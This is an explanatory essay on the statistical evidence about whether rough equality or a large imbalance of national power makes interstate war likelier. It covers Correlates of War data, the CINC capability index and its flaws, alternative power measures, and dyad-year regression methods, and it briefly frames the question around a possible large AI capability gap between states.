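# Power parity, preponderance and interstate war: the statistical evidence and what it can say about a very large AI capability gap

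## The two rival predictions and how they came to be tested

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether war is likelier between two states of similar strength or between a strong state and a weak one. They call rough equality of capability *parity* and a large advantage *preponderance*. Studies differ on how large the advantage must be, though ten to one is a common threshold. One side of the debate recommends that rivals match each other's capabilities, and the other that one state stay well ahead. The debate also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), a technology in which one state might gain a very large lead.

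### The two arguments

The balance-of-power school holds that equal power keeps the peace. Quincy Wright, Inis Claude, Hans Morgenthau, John Mearsheimer and others reason that a state has to moderate its demands when it faces an equal, and lacks that check when it doesn't. Arnold Wolfers thought that a balance restraining everybody may serve peace better than dominance even by a state with peaceful intentions. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, points out that several of these writers meant the claim to cover two states on their own. Wright, for example, expected a world of two states to be very unstable unless they were very nearly equal or their frontiers were far apart or hard to cross. Another version of the argument is about alliances, and holds that the more states there are, and the more even their strength, the more coalitions could form to block any one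 of them. Studies that look at each pair of states separately cannot test this version.

The preponderance school draws the opposite conclusion. A. F. K. Organski, its best-known member, wrote that the much stronger side "need not fight at all to get what it wants", and that the weaker side would be foolish to fight. The historian Geoffrey Blainey reached a similar view by different reasoning in *The Causes of War* (1973). He argued that wars begin when two governments disagree about which is stronger, and that near-equals have the most room to disagree. Moul (1985), in *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, used the balance-of-power writers' own premise that nobody can measure power precisely to argue against them, predicting that great powers within reach of each other would fight as they approached parity.

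Each school may be right about one effect of a power gap. Suppose two states dispute a stretch of territory and a war would give all of it to the winner. A state with an even chance of winning can expect half the territory from fighting, minus its losses from the war, so it will probably refuse a settlement that leaves it a quarter. If its chance falls to one in ten, a quarter is more than it could expect from fighting, which is Organski's point. But the stronger state knows this too and has no reason to keep offering a quarter. It may offer a twentieth, and whether the weaker state accepts depends on how much it fears the losses from a war. As the gap widens, the weaker state will accept worse terms, which makes war less likely, but the stronger state will demand more, which makes war more likely. Verbal argument cannot establish which effect is larger. Powell compared them in a formal model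 of bargaining, while most researchers turned to the historical record.

### What counts as a war

Nearly all of the statistical work uses data from the Correlates of War (COW) project, founded by the political scientist J. David Singer and the historian Melvin Small. Its records begin in 1816. Singer and Small defined war by its deaths, and Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* sets out the rules. A war is sustained combat between organised armed forces that kills at least 1,000 military personnel, and the project later specified that these deaths must fall within twelve months. An interstate war has a recognised member of the state system on each side, and the 1,000 deaths are counted across all the member states involved. A state counts as a participant if it loses 100 troops or sends 1,000 into active combat.

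These rules matter a good deal when studying very unequal conflicts. An invasion in which the smaller country collapses within days may kill too few soldiers to qualify as a war, as happened when the United States invaded Grenada in 1983. COW also keeps a separate list, now called extra-state wars, for wars between a state and a political entity outside the state system. Some of these entities were colonies, while others were independent but had too few people to qualify as members or lacked recognition from other states. The interstate list therefore omits much of the colonial conquest of the nineteenth century, including many of the period's most unequal conflicts. It probably understates how often very strong states attacked much weaker opponents.

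A *militarized interstate dispute* is a confrontation short of war in which one government deliberately and openly threatens, displays or uses force against another state. Most disputes never become wars. Even among disputes with major powers on both sides, Singer found that 14 percent escalated to war before 1939 and close to none after 1946 (reported in Siverson and Ward 2002, *The Long Peace*).

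A *dyad* is a pair of states, and a *dyad-year* is one pair observed for one year. Since n states form n(n − 1)/2 dyads, a hundred states observed for fifty years produce 247,500 dyad-years. War is very rare among them. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng 2001) covers all 303,814 dyad-years since the Second World War and counts 1,042 of them, or 0.34 percent, as at war. That count is high enough that it probably includes some fighting below the COW threshold. Most pairs have almost nothing to do with each other; King and Zeng's example is Burkina Faso and St. Lucia. If parity were found to double the risk of war in a dyad-year, the risk would therefore still be very small.

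### The first tests, on the system as a whole

Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the first quantitative test in 1972 as "Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965". They treated the major powers as a single system, rather than comparing pairs of states, and asked whether more war followed when capability was concentrated in a few powers or spread among many. Wayman, who reused their data in *Bipolarity and War*, describes how they measured capability and war. There were between four and eight major powers at any one time. The researchers measured their capability every five years, but moved three of the readings to 1913, 1938 and 1946 so that the world wars would not distort them. Each power's capability is its share of a composite of material indicators, the ancestor of today's CINC score. The outcome is the number of nation-months of war in the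 years after each reading, where one power at war for one month counts as one.

A single index expresses how unequal the powers were. It is the standard deviation of their shares, rescaled to run from 0, when all are equal, to 1, when one power holds everything:

CON = √[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here s is each power's share and n is the number of powers. If five powers each hold a fifth, the index is 0. If one holds 40 percent and the other four hold 15 percent each, the squared shares sum to 0.25, and the index is also 0.25.

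The result differed by century. In the nineteenth century there was less war when capability was spread evenly, as the balance-of-power school would expect, but in the twentieth there was less war when capability was concentrated.

Both halves of this result should be treated with caution. Measurements every five years from 1820 to 1965 give only about thirty observations, or roughly fifteen per century. Nation-months also measure the amount of war rather than how often it breaks out, so a world war in which seven or eight major powers fight for years outweighs decades of smaller wars. Wayman found that capabilities were least concentrated around the turn of the century and just before the Second World War. The two largest wars in the data therefore followed periods of comparatively even capability, and they alone could account for much of the twentieth-century result.

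Wayman's own analysis separates the frequency of wars from their size. The two strongest powers held less than half of all major-power capability in 34 percent of the years, and 27 percent of the wars broke out in those years, slightly fewer than expected by chance. But three quarters of those wars were large, compared with one quarter of the wars that began when the top two held more than half. Wars therefore tended to be larger when capability was spread more evenly, but apparently not more frequent. Wayman reports that the link with size also holds for the nineteenth century. This seems at odds with the 1972 finding for that century and suggests that the results depend partly on which outcome is measured.

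In studies from 1992 and 1994, Edward Mansfield dropped the assumption that the relation was a straight line and fitted a curve to system-level data. War was least likely when capability was either evenly spread or highly concentrated, and most likely in between. If two samples cover opposite slopes of such a curve, fitting a straight line to each can give opposite results. This may partly explain why the results differed between the centuries, though the low concentration before the world wars fits the explanation badly. Other researchers' findings also conflict. In Powell's 1996 list, Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss find equality more stable, Woosang Kim and William Moul find preponderance more stable, and two further sets of studies find no significant relation.

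### From the system to pairs of states

An index for the whole system leaves out who fought whom, and better data would not fix that. In the earlier example of five powers, one holds 40 percent and the other four hold 15 percent each, so six of the ten pairs are exact equals. If two of the smaller powers go to war, a system-level test counts a war under concentration, although the belligerents were at parity. Organski's argument, and Wright's about a world of two, concern what one state will demand of another. To test them, a researcher has to know the relative strength of the states in each pair, including the pairs that stayed at peace.

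Counting pairs also changes the comparison between periods. Siverson and Ward calculate that the major powers formed 19.9 pairs in an average year between 1871 and 1913, as their number rose from six to eight, but only 11.8 between 1947 and 2000. The earlier period had about 70 percent more pairs that could have gone to war in an average year, so a similar amount of peace would be more remarkable then. Siverson and Ward count only ten wars since 1816 with a major power on each side, too few to separate the effect of relative power from the effects of borders, alliances or type of government.

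Including minor powers and counting each pair of states in each year (a dyad-year) as an observation makes the dataset far larger, but the evidence grows by less than the number of observations. King and Zeng show that the few dyad-years with wars contain most of the information, and that a researcher could delete nearly 300,000 peaceful ones from their data with only a minor effect on the conclusions.

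Studies of pairs of states began to appear in the 1970s. One by Wayne Ferris supported the balance-of-power view, but later studies by David Garnham and Erich Weede, all from 1976, went against it. Moul objected that such work examines pairs "wrenched from the fabric of interstate relations". The objection has some force, because a state with powerful allies is less weak than its own resources suggest, and the governments that went to war in 1914 were hardly considering one opponent at a time.

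The approach prevailed all the same, largely through *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) by Stuart Bremer, who had helped to write the 1972 test. Bremer compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 on seven characteristics, including relative power. Ray (2005), in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)*, explains that the innovation was to combine such a long period with a statistical model that estimates the influence of all the characteristics together. R. J. Rummel had already analysed 62,404 dyad-years, but only from 1976 to 1980, and Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali had covered 1816 to 1976 without a model of several causes. Estimating the influences together matters for the question of parity because equal pairs may differ from unequal ones in other ways, such as how often they share a border. By 2005, Croco and Teo, in *Assessing the Dyadic Approach to Interstate Conflict Processes*,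 called the dyad the "analytical cornerstone" of quantitative research on interstate conflict.

Even when researchers study pairs of states, their results depend on how they arrange the data. *The Balance of Power and War*, a recent online textbook chapter, analyses militarized confrontations from 1816 to 2014 in two ways. The first enters each pair twice a year, once with each state as the possible initiator, and finds that a state is more likely to start a confrontation the stronger it is relative to the other. The chapter counts this in favour of the balance-of-power school. The second enters each pair once a year and finds that unequal pairs have fewer confrontations than equal ones, which favours the opposing school. The two results answer different questions and can both be true, although the chapter treats them as contradictory. The stronger state in a pair may be more likely to start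 a confrontation, even if very unequal pairs have fewer confrontations overall. In both analyses, the predicted chance of a confrontation barely changes with the ratio of power.

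## How capability is measured, and how well the measure predicts who wins

If the chance of a confrontation barely changes with the ratio of power, either relative power has little to do with conflict or researchers are measuring power badly. Most rely on one index, the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the Correlates of War project calculates from six statistics on population, industry and armed forces. If the index ranks states wrongly, it could hide a real effect of parity or produce a false one.

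Power is almost impossible to observe. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined it as the ability of A to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do, so measuring it requires knowing what B would have done without A. *The Balance of Power and War* contrasts this with Morgenthau's approach, which lists nine components of national power: geography, resources, industrial capacity, military preparedness, population, national character, morale, and the quality of diplomacy and of government. Most conflict researchers have followed Morgenthau but measure only the components they can count. Estimates of troop numbers and steel production go back to 1816, but there is no comparable series for morale.

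### Building the score

The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) explains how the project measures national capability. The project wanted indicators that meant roughly the same thing in 1816 as today, and in Europe as in North Africa, which ruled out most candidates. It chose total population and urban population for the demographic dimension, iron and steel production and energy consumption for the industrial dimension, and military spending and military personnel for the military dimension.

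To calculate a score, add up each indicator over all states in a given year and divide each state's figure by that total. A state with 300,000 soldiers in a world with 20 million has a personnel share of 0.015. The CINC score is the average of the state's six shares:

CINCᵢ = (1/6) Σₖ (xᵢₖ / Xₖ)

Here xᵢₖ is the figure for state i on indicator k, and Xₖ is the total for all states on that indicator. A score of 1 would mean that one state had all the world's people, steel and soldiers. The United States in 1945 has the highest score on record, according to the documentation for the peacesciencer software package.

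Take two invented states. A is populous and industrial, while B is smaller and spends heavily on its armed forces.

| Share of the world total | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Urban population | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Iron and steel production | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Energy consumption | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Military spending | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Military personnel | 0.09 | 0.04 |
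| **CINC score (average)** | **0.11** | **0.06** |

A scores nearly twice as high as B, although B outspends it on defence by five to one. Whether that score is sensible depends on the kind of war, which the equal weights don't take into account. A could turn its steel and population into armies in a war of several years, but B would probably have the advantage in a war of several weeks.

Events elsewhere can also change the comparison between two states, because every figure is a share of a world total. If other countries build enough steelworks to double world output, A's steel share falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and B's from 0.04 to 0.02. A's overall lead over B then shrinks a little, although neither state has changed.

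### Shares and ratios

To compare the two states in a dyad, researchers commonly use the *capability share*, the stronger state's score divided by the sum of both scores. For A and B it is 0.11/0.17, or 0.65. Other studies use the ratio of the stronger score to the weaker. If s is the share and r the ratio, then

s = r/(1 + r) and r = s/(1 − s)

When two states are equal, each has a 0.5 share of their combined capability. The stronger state's share is 0.67 if it leads by two to one, 0.75 at three to one, 0.91 at ten to one and 0.99 at a hundred to one.

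The two forms contain the same information but behave differently in a statistical model. Moving from two to one to three to one raises the share by 0.08, and so does moving from ten to one to a hundred to one. A model that is linear in the share therefore gives these two changes the same effect. Many researchers prefer the logarithm of the ratio, and on that scale the move from ten to a hundred is nearly six times as large as the move from two to three. The data on ordinary pairs do not show which scale is right for extreme ones.

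Gibler (2017), in the appendix to *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, shows that results can depend on how the capability ratio is constructed. He analysed the onset of militarized disputes in about 650,000 dyad-years. When he divided the weaker state's score by the stronger's, the ratio was statistically significant in only one of six models. When he divided the stronger state's score by the weaker's, it was significant in most of them. A few extremely unequal pairs produced this effect, because pairing a tiny island state with a great power gives an enormous ratio. The effect vanished once he controlled for small islands.

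### Faults in the data

The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the current release, runs to 2022, six years further than version 6.0. It uses the same six indicators as in the 1970s. None measures computing power, so a lead in AI would raise a state's score only through its data centres' energy use or its military budget.

Many of the figures are estimates, and some are missing. When a figure is missing, the project leaves it out of both the world total and the state's average. About 83 percent of the scores in version 5.0 use all six indicators, and almost all the others use four or five. Dropping an indicator can distort the score. If A's military spending were unknown, A's score would rise from 0.11 to 0.126, because the calculation would omit A's weakest indicator. Military spending is the figure most often missing. By Gibler's count, it is absent for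 14 percent of state-years (one state in one year) between 1816 and 2001. He points out that governments have reasons to hide their spending and that records disappear in wars, so the gaps probably fall in some of the years that matter most for studying conflict.

Iron and steel production is zero in 56 percent of state-years. Most of those zeros are probably correct, since many poor countries make no steel, but they mean that a sixth of the score doesn't help distinguish one minor state from another. Only 39 percent of state-years have nonzero figures for all six components. The recorded figures also vary in quality. Gibler traced 95 percent of the energy values to an identifiable source, 87 percent of the total population values and 44 percent of the iron and steel values. He could trace only 21 percent of the urban population values, and most of the rest came from interpolation or regression.

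The definitions have also changed. Military spending is in British pounds until 1913 and in US dollars afterwards. The industrial series switches from iron to steel. The urban population figure covers people in cities of more than 100,000 until 2001, and people in urban areas of more than 300,000 from 2002. The project warns that this change may cause a jump in the data. Dividing by a world total removes some of these problems, because the definitions change for every country at once, but it cannot correct for a country whose people live mostly in towns of 200,000, which were counted until 2001 but not afterwards.

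Because the scores average whatever indicators are available, their total for a year can be slightly above or below 1. Gibler took the 1816 total of 1.05 for an error, but it need not be one. The data have also contained real errors. An earlier version gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about one million, and correcting that entry cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. The error had made Russia look equal to a state with a score of 0.11, when it had less than half that state's strength.

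Errors of this size are rare for large states but probably common for small ones, and very unequal pairs usually include a small state. These errors affect the capability share less than the capability ratio. Halving a minor state's score turns a lead of 100 to 1 into 200 to 1, but raises the stronger state's share only from 0.990 to 0.995.

### What the index leaves out

The project excluded location and terrain because they describe the relation between two states more than either state on its own. An island is hard for its neighbours to invade, for example, but its distance from an opponent depends on who the opponent is. The project excluded political institutions, legitimacy and the competence of military leaders because it saw them as determining how efficiently a state uses its capabilities, not as capabilities themselves. It also acknowledged that its method assumes equal figures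 make equal contributions, so a soldier with a musket counts the same as one with a machine gun in the same year.

The index reflects nuclear weapons only through what a state spends on them and the personnel who handle them, so a small arsenal that can deter an invasion adds almost nothing to the score. The index leaves out allies, which was part of Moul's complaint about studying pairs in isolation. It also leaves out willingness to bear losses, which probably decided the Vietnam War, although the United States was far ahead on every industrial and financial measure.

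The project said it was an open question how well material capabilities account for success in diplomacy, crisis, or war, and that evidence was mounting that the two differ in important ways. It never offered CINC as "the most comprehensive predictor" of such success, so researchers who use the score to forecast who would win are claiming more for it than the project did.

Distance has attracted the most attempts at repair. The economist Kenneth Boulding described a "loss-of-strength gradient" in 1962: a state's power declines the further from home it has to fight. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita turned the idea into a formula in 1981:

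adjusted power = power^log₁₀(d + 10 − e)

Here d is the distance to the opponent in days of travel and e is about 2.718. When d equals e, the exponent is 1 and power is unchanged; at greater distances, power falls. If an opponent is 5,000 miles away and an army covers 500 miles a day, d is 10 and the exponent is about 1.24. This reduces a score of 0.2 to 0.14, a loss of about a third, and a score of 0.002 to less than 0.0005, a loss of more than three quarters. The formula assumes that weak states lose a far larger share of their power over distance, so it makes most distant pairs look even less equal than their raw scores suggest.

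*Power, Parity, and Place* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2025) argues that research on relative power still generally overlooks the gradient, and that this is one reason the dispute between parity and preponderance has dragged on. This is surely right for pairs such as Bolivia and Mongolia, whose relative strength hardly matters because neither can reach the other. The omission may matter less for the overall findings, since Gibler's conclusions stayed the same when he repeated his tests with distance-adjusted scores.

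### Why gross resources flatter populous states

China entered the Correlates of War list of states in 1860 with a CINC score of 0.174, more than a sixth of the world's capabilities. That October, a British and French expedition occupied Beijing and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. China's score reflected its population, but most of its people were farmers who ate nearly everything they grew, so they contributed little that the government could use in a war.

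The same feature affects today's most important comparison, between the United States and China. The table below uses World Bank figures for population and the economy and Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates of military spending. All figures are for 2024 except the CINC score, which is for 2012 and comes from the 2017 release.

| Measure | Stronger state | Ratio | Capability share |
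|---|---|---|---|
| Total population | China | 4.1 to 1 | 0.81 |
| CINC (2012) | China | 1.6 to 1 | 0.61 |
| GDP at purchasing power | China | 1.3 to 1 | 0.57 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | United States | 1.6 to 1 | 0.61 |
| Military spending | United States | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 |
| GDP × GDP per head, at purchasing power | United States | 2.4 to 1 | 0.71 |
| GDP × GDP per head, at market rates | United States | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |

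Depending on the measure, China and the United States are near-equals with China slightly ahead, or the United States has the ten-to-one lead that many studies call preponderance. China's advantage on CINC owes much to steel production. China makes more than half of the world's steel and the United States about 4 percent, but this gap reflects construction more than military strength.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the simplest alternative. Some early researchers used it because a larger economy can pay for larger forces. It also captures industries that did not exist when the project chose its indicators. But it counts output that a poor population consumes merely to stay alive. It also requires a choice between market exchange rates, which suit goods that a government buys abroad, and purchasing power parity, which better reflects what it can buy at home, including soldiers' labor. That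 choice determines whether the United States or China ranks higher.

The political scientist Michael Beckley proposed the product in the last two rows of the table in *The Power of Nations* (2018). He argued that GDP and CINC count gross resources and ignore three costs. A state has to spend resources on production, on the welfare of its people and on keeping order at home, and only the remainder is available for use against other states. No statistical office publishes that remainder, so Beckley used GDP per head as a rough guide to how efficiently a country produces and how much it has left over. If G is GDP and P is population, the index is

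G × (G/P) = G²/P

The measure divides by population, so if two countries have the same GDP, the one with fewer people counts as stronger. In CINC, a larger population raises a country's score.

Beckley tested the idea on long rivalries in which gross measures had been misleading, including Britain and China in the nineteenth century and the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. CINC ranked the Soviet Union above the United States through most of the 1970s and 1980s. He also tested the measures against the outcomes of wars and disputes over two centuries, and his index predicted the winner more often than GDP or CINC did. This is decent evidence that costs matter, but his formula is harder to defend. With World Bank figures for 2024, it rates Singapore about ninety times as powerful as Pakistan, which has 250 million people and nuclear weapons. Squaring GDP exaggerates the advantage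 of small rich countries, much as CINC exaggerates that of large poor ones.

Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz (2020) deduct one of the costs directly. Their *surplus domestic product* is GDP minus the cost of keeping the whole population at bare subsistence, on the reasoning that subsistence comes before military or other spending. In a hypothetical example, two countries each have a GDP of $500 billion, but one has 400 million people and the other has 50 million. With a subsistence allowance of $3 a day, or $1,095 a year, the larger population needs $438 billion, which leaves $62 billion. The smaller one needs about $55 billion, which leaves $445 billion, about seven times as much.

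This correction is large where most people live near subsistence, as in nineteenth-century China, and shrinks as countries grow richer. In China today, the subsistence allowance would remove only about 4 percent of GDP at purchasing power parity. Surplus domestic product therefore agrees with Beckley's index for 1860 but not for today, when it leaves China ahead of the United States. They differ because Beckley holds that poverty still reduces a country's power once everybody has enough to eat, since a government must also provide health care, pensions and police, and poorer economies use more labour and capital for the same output.

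Mark Souva's *material military power*, published in 2023 and covering 1865 to 2019, is based on the armed forces and weapons technology that each state actually has. Population and industry affect what a state could eventually build, but a government deciding whether to fight this year will look at existing forces. This approach seems right for short wars. It is weaker for long ones. In 1941, for example, the American army was still small, but American factories were about to supply much of the Allied war effort. A researcher testing whether parity leads to war has to decide which kind of strength governments had in mind, and the answer may well differ between 1914 and 1990.

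All these measures correlate strongly with one another, and *The Balance of Power and War* concludes that replacing one with another is unlikely to make a massive difference. That is plausible for the dataset as a whole, because most pairs consist of a large state and a small one, or of two small ones on different continents, and any index will put the United States above Honduras. But the measures diverge for pairs of large countries with different levels of income, and the great wars have come from those pairs.

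### Predicting who wins

Beckley counted how often the stronger side won. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) set a more demanding test by measuring how well relative capability predicts the outcome of militarized disputes in general. Their "capability ratio", one state's CINC score as a share of the two states' total, is the same as the capability share. They found it "barely better than random guessing".

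Carroll and Kenkel's test is hard because most disputes end in stalemate. A forecaster who always predicts stalemate will usually be right without knowing anything about the states involved. Doing better requires predicting which disputes will produce a winner as well as which side will win. A ten-to-one advantage may make the stronger state the likelier winner without helping much to predict whether either side will win. Forecasts based on CINC can therefore pick the winner of decisive conflicts reasonably often, as in Beckley's comparison, and still fail badly on this test.

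Carroll and Kenkel then tried to find out whether the fault lay in the six indicators or in the way CINC combines them. They used a range of statistical methods, from conventional regression to decision trees and neural networks, to estimate from past disputes which combinations of the two states' indicators had gone with victory, defeat or stalemate. According to their replication data, they first filled the gaps in the capability data by multiple imputation, which produces several plausible versions of each missing figure so that the uncertainty carries through to the results. They then fitted the models to each completed dataset and combined the models' forecasts in an ensemble. The combined forecast, which they called the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, is available for any pair of states in any year, including pairs that never had a dispute.

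The DOE score was "an order of magnitude better" than the capability ratio at predicting outcomes, which can only mean that its improvement over guessing was about ten times as large. If guessing scored 60 out of 100 and the capability ratio scored 61, a tenfold improvement would bring the new score to 70. Even the DOE score fails to predict many outcomes, as one would expect given that it includes no information on terrain, allies or what the dispute was about.

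Because both measures use the same underlying data, the size of the gain implies that CINC discards useful information when it gives every indicator the same weight in every period and then reduces the two states to a single fraction. Steel output might matter a great deal in 1914 and hardly at all in 2000. Extra soldiers might be valuable only to a state that can afford to equip them. A formula with six equal weights cannot represent either possibility, but a flexible model can learn both if the record contains enough cases.

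The new score also helped with questions other than who wins. Carroll and Kenkel repeated 18 published studies that had included relative power only as a control, on subjects ranging from capitalism and peace to international river treaties. Replacing the capability ratio with DOE scores usually improved the fit, both on the data used for estimation and on held-out data. The held-out results are more persuasive because a complicated measure can always fit the data used for estimation. In a separate replication of a study by William Reed and colleagues, switching to DOE scores reversed the conclusion about when conflict is most likely.

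DOE scores also have drawbacks. Nobody can calculate one by hand or explain briefly why it favours one side. The score is a set of probabilities, so it has no direct equivalent of a capability ratio such as "ten to one", and theories about parity have to be restated in terms of an even chance of winning. That may be an advantage, since bargaining models have always used chances of winning. A more serious limit is that the models are trained only on combinations of capabilities that have occurred. For a pair of states more unequal than any in the record, or unequal in a resource that none of the six indicators covers, the score is an extrapolation.

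A different approach is to ignore resources and work backwards from results, as sports rankings do. *Modeling “Effectiveness” in International Relations* applies the Bradley–Terry model, in which each state has a hidden ability λ and the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂)

A researcher estimates the abilities that best fit the record of wins and losses. The expression for the probability of winning has the same form as the capability share, so the share would be a forecast if CINC scores were proportional to ability. A state with a share of 0.75 would then win three quarters of its decisive contests. The method needs a record of contests, but the states whose relative strength matters most to the parity debate have often avoided fighting each other.

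### The disputes that never happened

All these tests look only at disputes that took place, and governments choose which disputes to enter. A weak state facing an obviously stronger opponent will often concede before anybody makes a threat. When it does resist, it may have an advantage that the statistics miss, such as mountains, a powerful patron or a population willing to suffer. The observed disputes would then be the ones in which visible strength predicts the outcome poorly, so CINC could look useless in these tests even if it measures power well in general.

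Suppose that in each of 100 disagreements one side has a ten-to-one advantage in CINC. In 90 of them, the weaker state has no hidden advantage and would win only one fight in twenty. In the other ten, it has a hidden advantage that gives it an even chance. If all 100 led to fights, the stronger side would win about 90. But the 90 weaker states without a hidden advantage know they would probably lose and give way, so the dataset contains only the other ten disagreements, of which the stronger side wins five. A researcher would conclude that a tenfold advantage doesn't help a state win, even though it made the weaker side give way in 90 of the 100 disagreements.

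Some selection of this kind almost certainly happens, so Carroll and Kenkel's result cannot show that material strength is unimportant. It would be surprising if strength were unimportant, because small states seldom defy large neighbours on matters the neighbours care about. But the selection argument is only a partial defence of CINC, for two reasons.

Militarized disputes include threats, so if a strong state openly threatens force and the weak state gives in, the dataset counts this as a dispute that the strong state won. It omits only the concessions made before any open threat and the demands that weak states never dare to make. These may be numerous, but selection distorts the dataset less than it would distort a list of wars, where both sides have already chosen to fight.

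The DOE score is the bigger problem for CINC's defenders. It uses the same visible indicators and comes from the same selected disputes, yet it predicts outcomes much better. If selection had removed the whole relationship between visible strength and outcomes, no combination of the six indicators would have worked. A defender could reply that governments judge strength crudely, much as CINC measures it, so selection removes the predictive value of the crude measure but not of subtler combinations. Or the models may have learned which kinds of state tend to end up in stalemates, which helps prediction but is not quite the same as measuring strength. Both replies are possible, but the simplest reading is that equal weighting is a poor way to combine the indicators, and that selection makes it look somewhat worse than it is.

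Selection is also a problem for the DOE score, because its models are trained on pairs that had disputes and then used to forecast outcomes for all the pairs that did not. In the example above, a model trained only on the ten recorded fights would give the weak side an even chance in the other 90 disagreements, when its real chance was one in twenty. A measure can therefore be the best available predictor of who wins the disputes that occur and still understate how much a large advantage would help in a dispute that both sides have avoided.

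How well CINC predicts winners is only an indirect test of its value in the parity debate. Parity studies are about which pairs of states start fighting, and that depends on what governments believed about their chances beforehand. Leaders in 1914 read tables of population, steel output and army size much like the ones behind CINC. If such figures shaped their expectations, the index could be a reasonable measure for parity studies even where those expectations proved wrong.

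CINC's errors are systematic. They overrate populous, poor and steel-producing countries and underrate rich ones, which moves particular pairs between the equal and unequal categories. In 2012, China had 0.61 of the two countries' combined capability when compared with the United States on CINC. On Beckley's index, at market exchange rates, the United States led by about sixteen to one, a share of 0.94. The two countries did not go to war that year, so a researcher would record peace near parity using CINC but peace under preponderance using Beckley's index. Purely random errors would be fairly harmless, as they would just make the estimated influence of parity too small. In a regression with one explanatory variable, the estimate shrinks to the true effect multiplied by the fraction of the index's variation that is real, so an index that is half noise would show half of the effect.

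## What the pairwise data show about unequal and equal states

Researchers can use a capability index as evidence about war only if they compare the pairs of states that fought with the pairs that didn't. They usually do this with a dyad-year study, which treats every pair in every year as a separate trial in which a conflict either starts or doesn't. Most of these studies find that conflict is rarer when one state is far stronger than the other, but the difference is modest and depends on what counts as a conflict and which pairs are compared.

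### How a dyad-year study works

The researcher lists every pair of states that existed in each year and enters a 1 if a war or dispute began between them that year and a 0 if not. Later years of the same conflict usually don't count, because otherwise one long war would count as many short ones. *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes* (2007), which forecasts disputes between pairs of states during the Cold War, uses only the first year of each dispute because the aim is to predict how conflicts start.

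Researchers then add information about the two states in each pair. *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) combines six datasets, covering disputes, capabilities, alliances, trade, borders and political regimes. The capability and regime datasets describe single states, so researchers have to turn two figures into one for each pair. For capability, they usually use a ratio or its logarithm. For democracy, many use the lower of the two states' scores, on the theory that one dictatorship is enough to endanger the peace. *Triangulating War* (2018) treats a pair as jointly democratic if the lower score is above six on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10.

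Researchers control for borders, alliances and regimes so that they don't, for example, mistake an effect of proximity for an effect of parity. They often take all of these measurements from the year before, because a government that goes to war drafts soldiers and raises military spending, so figures from the same year could reflect the war instead of helping to explain it.

The final step is to estimate how each characteristic is related to conflict, usually by logistic regression. If p is the chance that a conflict starts in a given dyad-year, the model is

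ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of conflict. Each x is a characteristic of the pair, such as the logarithm of its capability ratio, and the coefficients b are those that best fit the record. Raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the odds by e to the power b₁, with everything else held constant.

In the Cold War forecasting study's data, a dispute began in 892 of 27,737 dyad-years, or 3.2 percent. The odds are 892 to 26,845, or 0.033. Suppose that two equal states face this risk and that the coefficient on the base-10 logarithm of the capability ratio is −0.3, a figure invented for illustration. A lead of ten to one raises the logarithm from zero to one and multiplies the odds by 0.74, so the yearly risk falls from 3.2 to 2.4 percent. At a hundred to one, it falls to 1.8 percent. If the risk stayed the same every year, the chance of at least one dispute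 in fifty years would be about 80 percent for the equal pair and 70 percent for the ten-to-one pair.

The same coefficient implies a much smaller change in risk for a pair that hardly ever fights. If two distant countries have a one in 10,000 chance of a dispute each year, a tenfold lead lowers it to about 0.75 in 10,000. The coefficient alone therefore doesn't measure how much a change in relative power raises or lowers the risk.

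The same pair of states appears in the data year after year, so fifty peaceful years between Norway and Sweden are not fifty independent pieces of evidence. To account for this, researchers commonly add the number of years since the pair's last conflict to the model and calculate margins of error that allow for similarity among observations of the same pair. Observations from a war between coalitions are not independent either. If four allies fight three opponents, the dataset can record twelve pairs at war, although the governments did not make twelve separate decisions.

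The other problem is that conflicts are rare. The Cold War study dealt with this by training its forecasting system on 500 dyad-years with a dispute and 500 without, leaving 392 with a dispute and 26,345 without for testing. A logistic regression on such a balanced sample would start from even odds, when the true odds of a dispute were about one to thirty. To correct for this, as King and Zeng explain, the researcher would subtract the natural logarithm of 30, about 3.4, from the constant b₀. The other coefficients need no such adjustment.

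### The early studies: neighbours in Asia and lethal violence

Erich Weede's 1976 article "Overwhelming Preponderance as a Pacifying Condition Among Contiguous Asian Dyads, 1950–1969" prompted much of the later interest in ten-to-one advantages. Weede compared pairs of neighbouring Asian states and found that a lead of ten to one substantially reduced the risk of war, while smaller leads did not. For instance, India and Pakistan went to war in 1965 even though India had about four times Pakistan's population.

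Restricting the study to neighbours was sensible because every state in the sample could reach its opponent. But it left a small number of pairs in one region over twenty years, and those years included the end of colonial rule and the start of the Cold War. The definition of a state also affects which conflicts are counted. China's army took control of Tibet in 1950, within Weede's period and region, but a list of interstate wars omits this very unequal conflict because Tibet was not a recognised member of the state system.

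David Garnham found in two articles, published the same year, that violence was more likely between relatively equal states. One article covered wars between pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and also considered geographical proximity. The other covered only five years, 1969 to 1973, but it looked at lethal violence, a much lower threshold than a war with 1,000 battle deaths. That threshold would include border clashes that lists of wars leave out.

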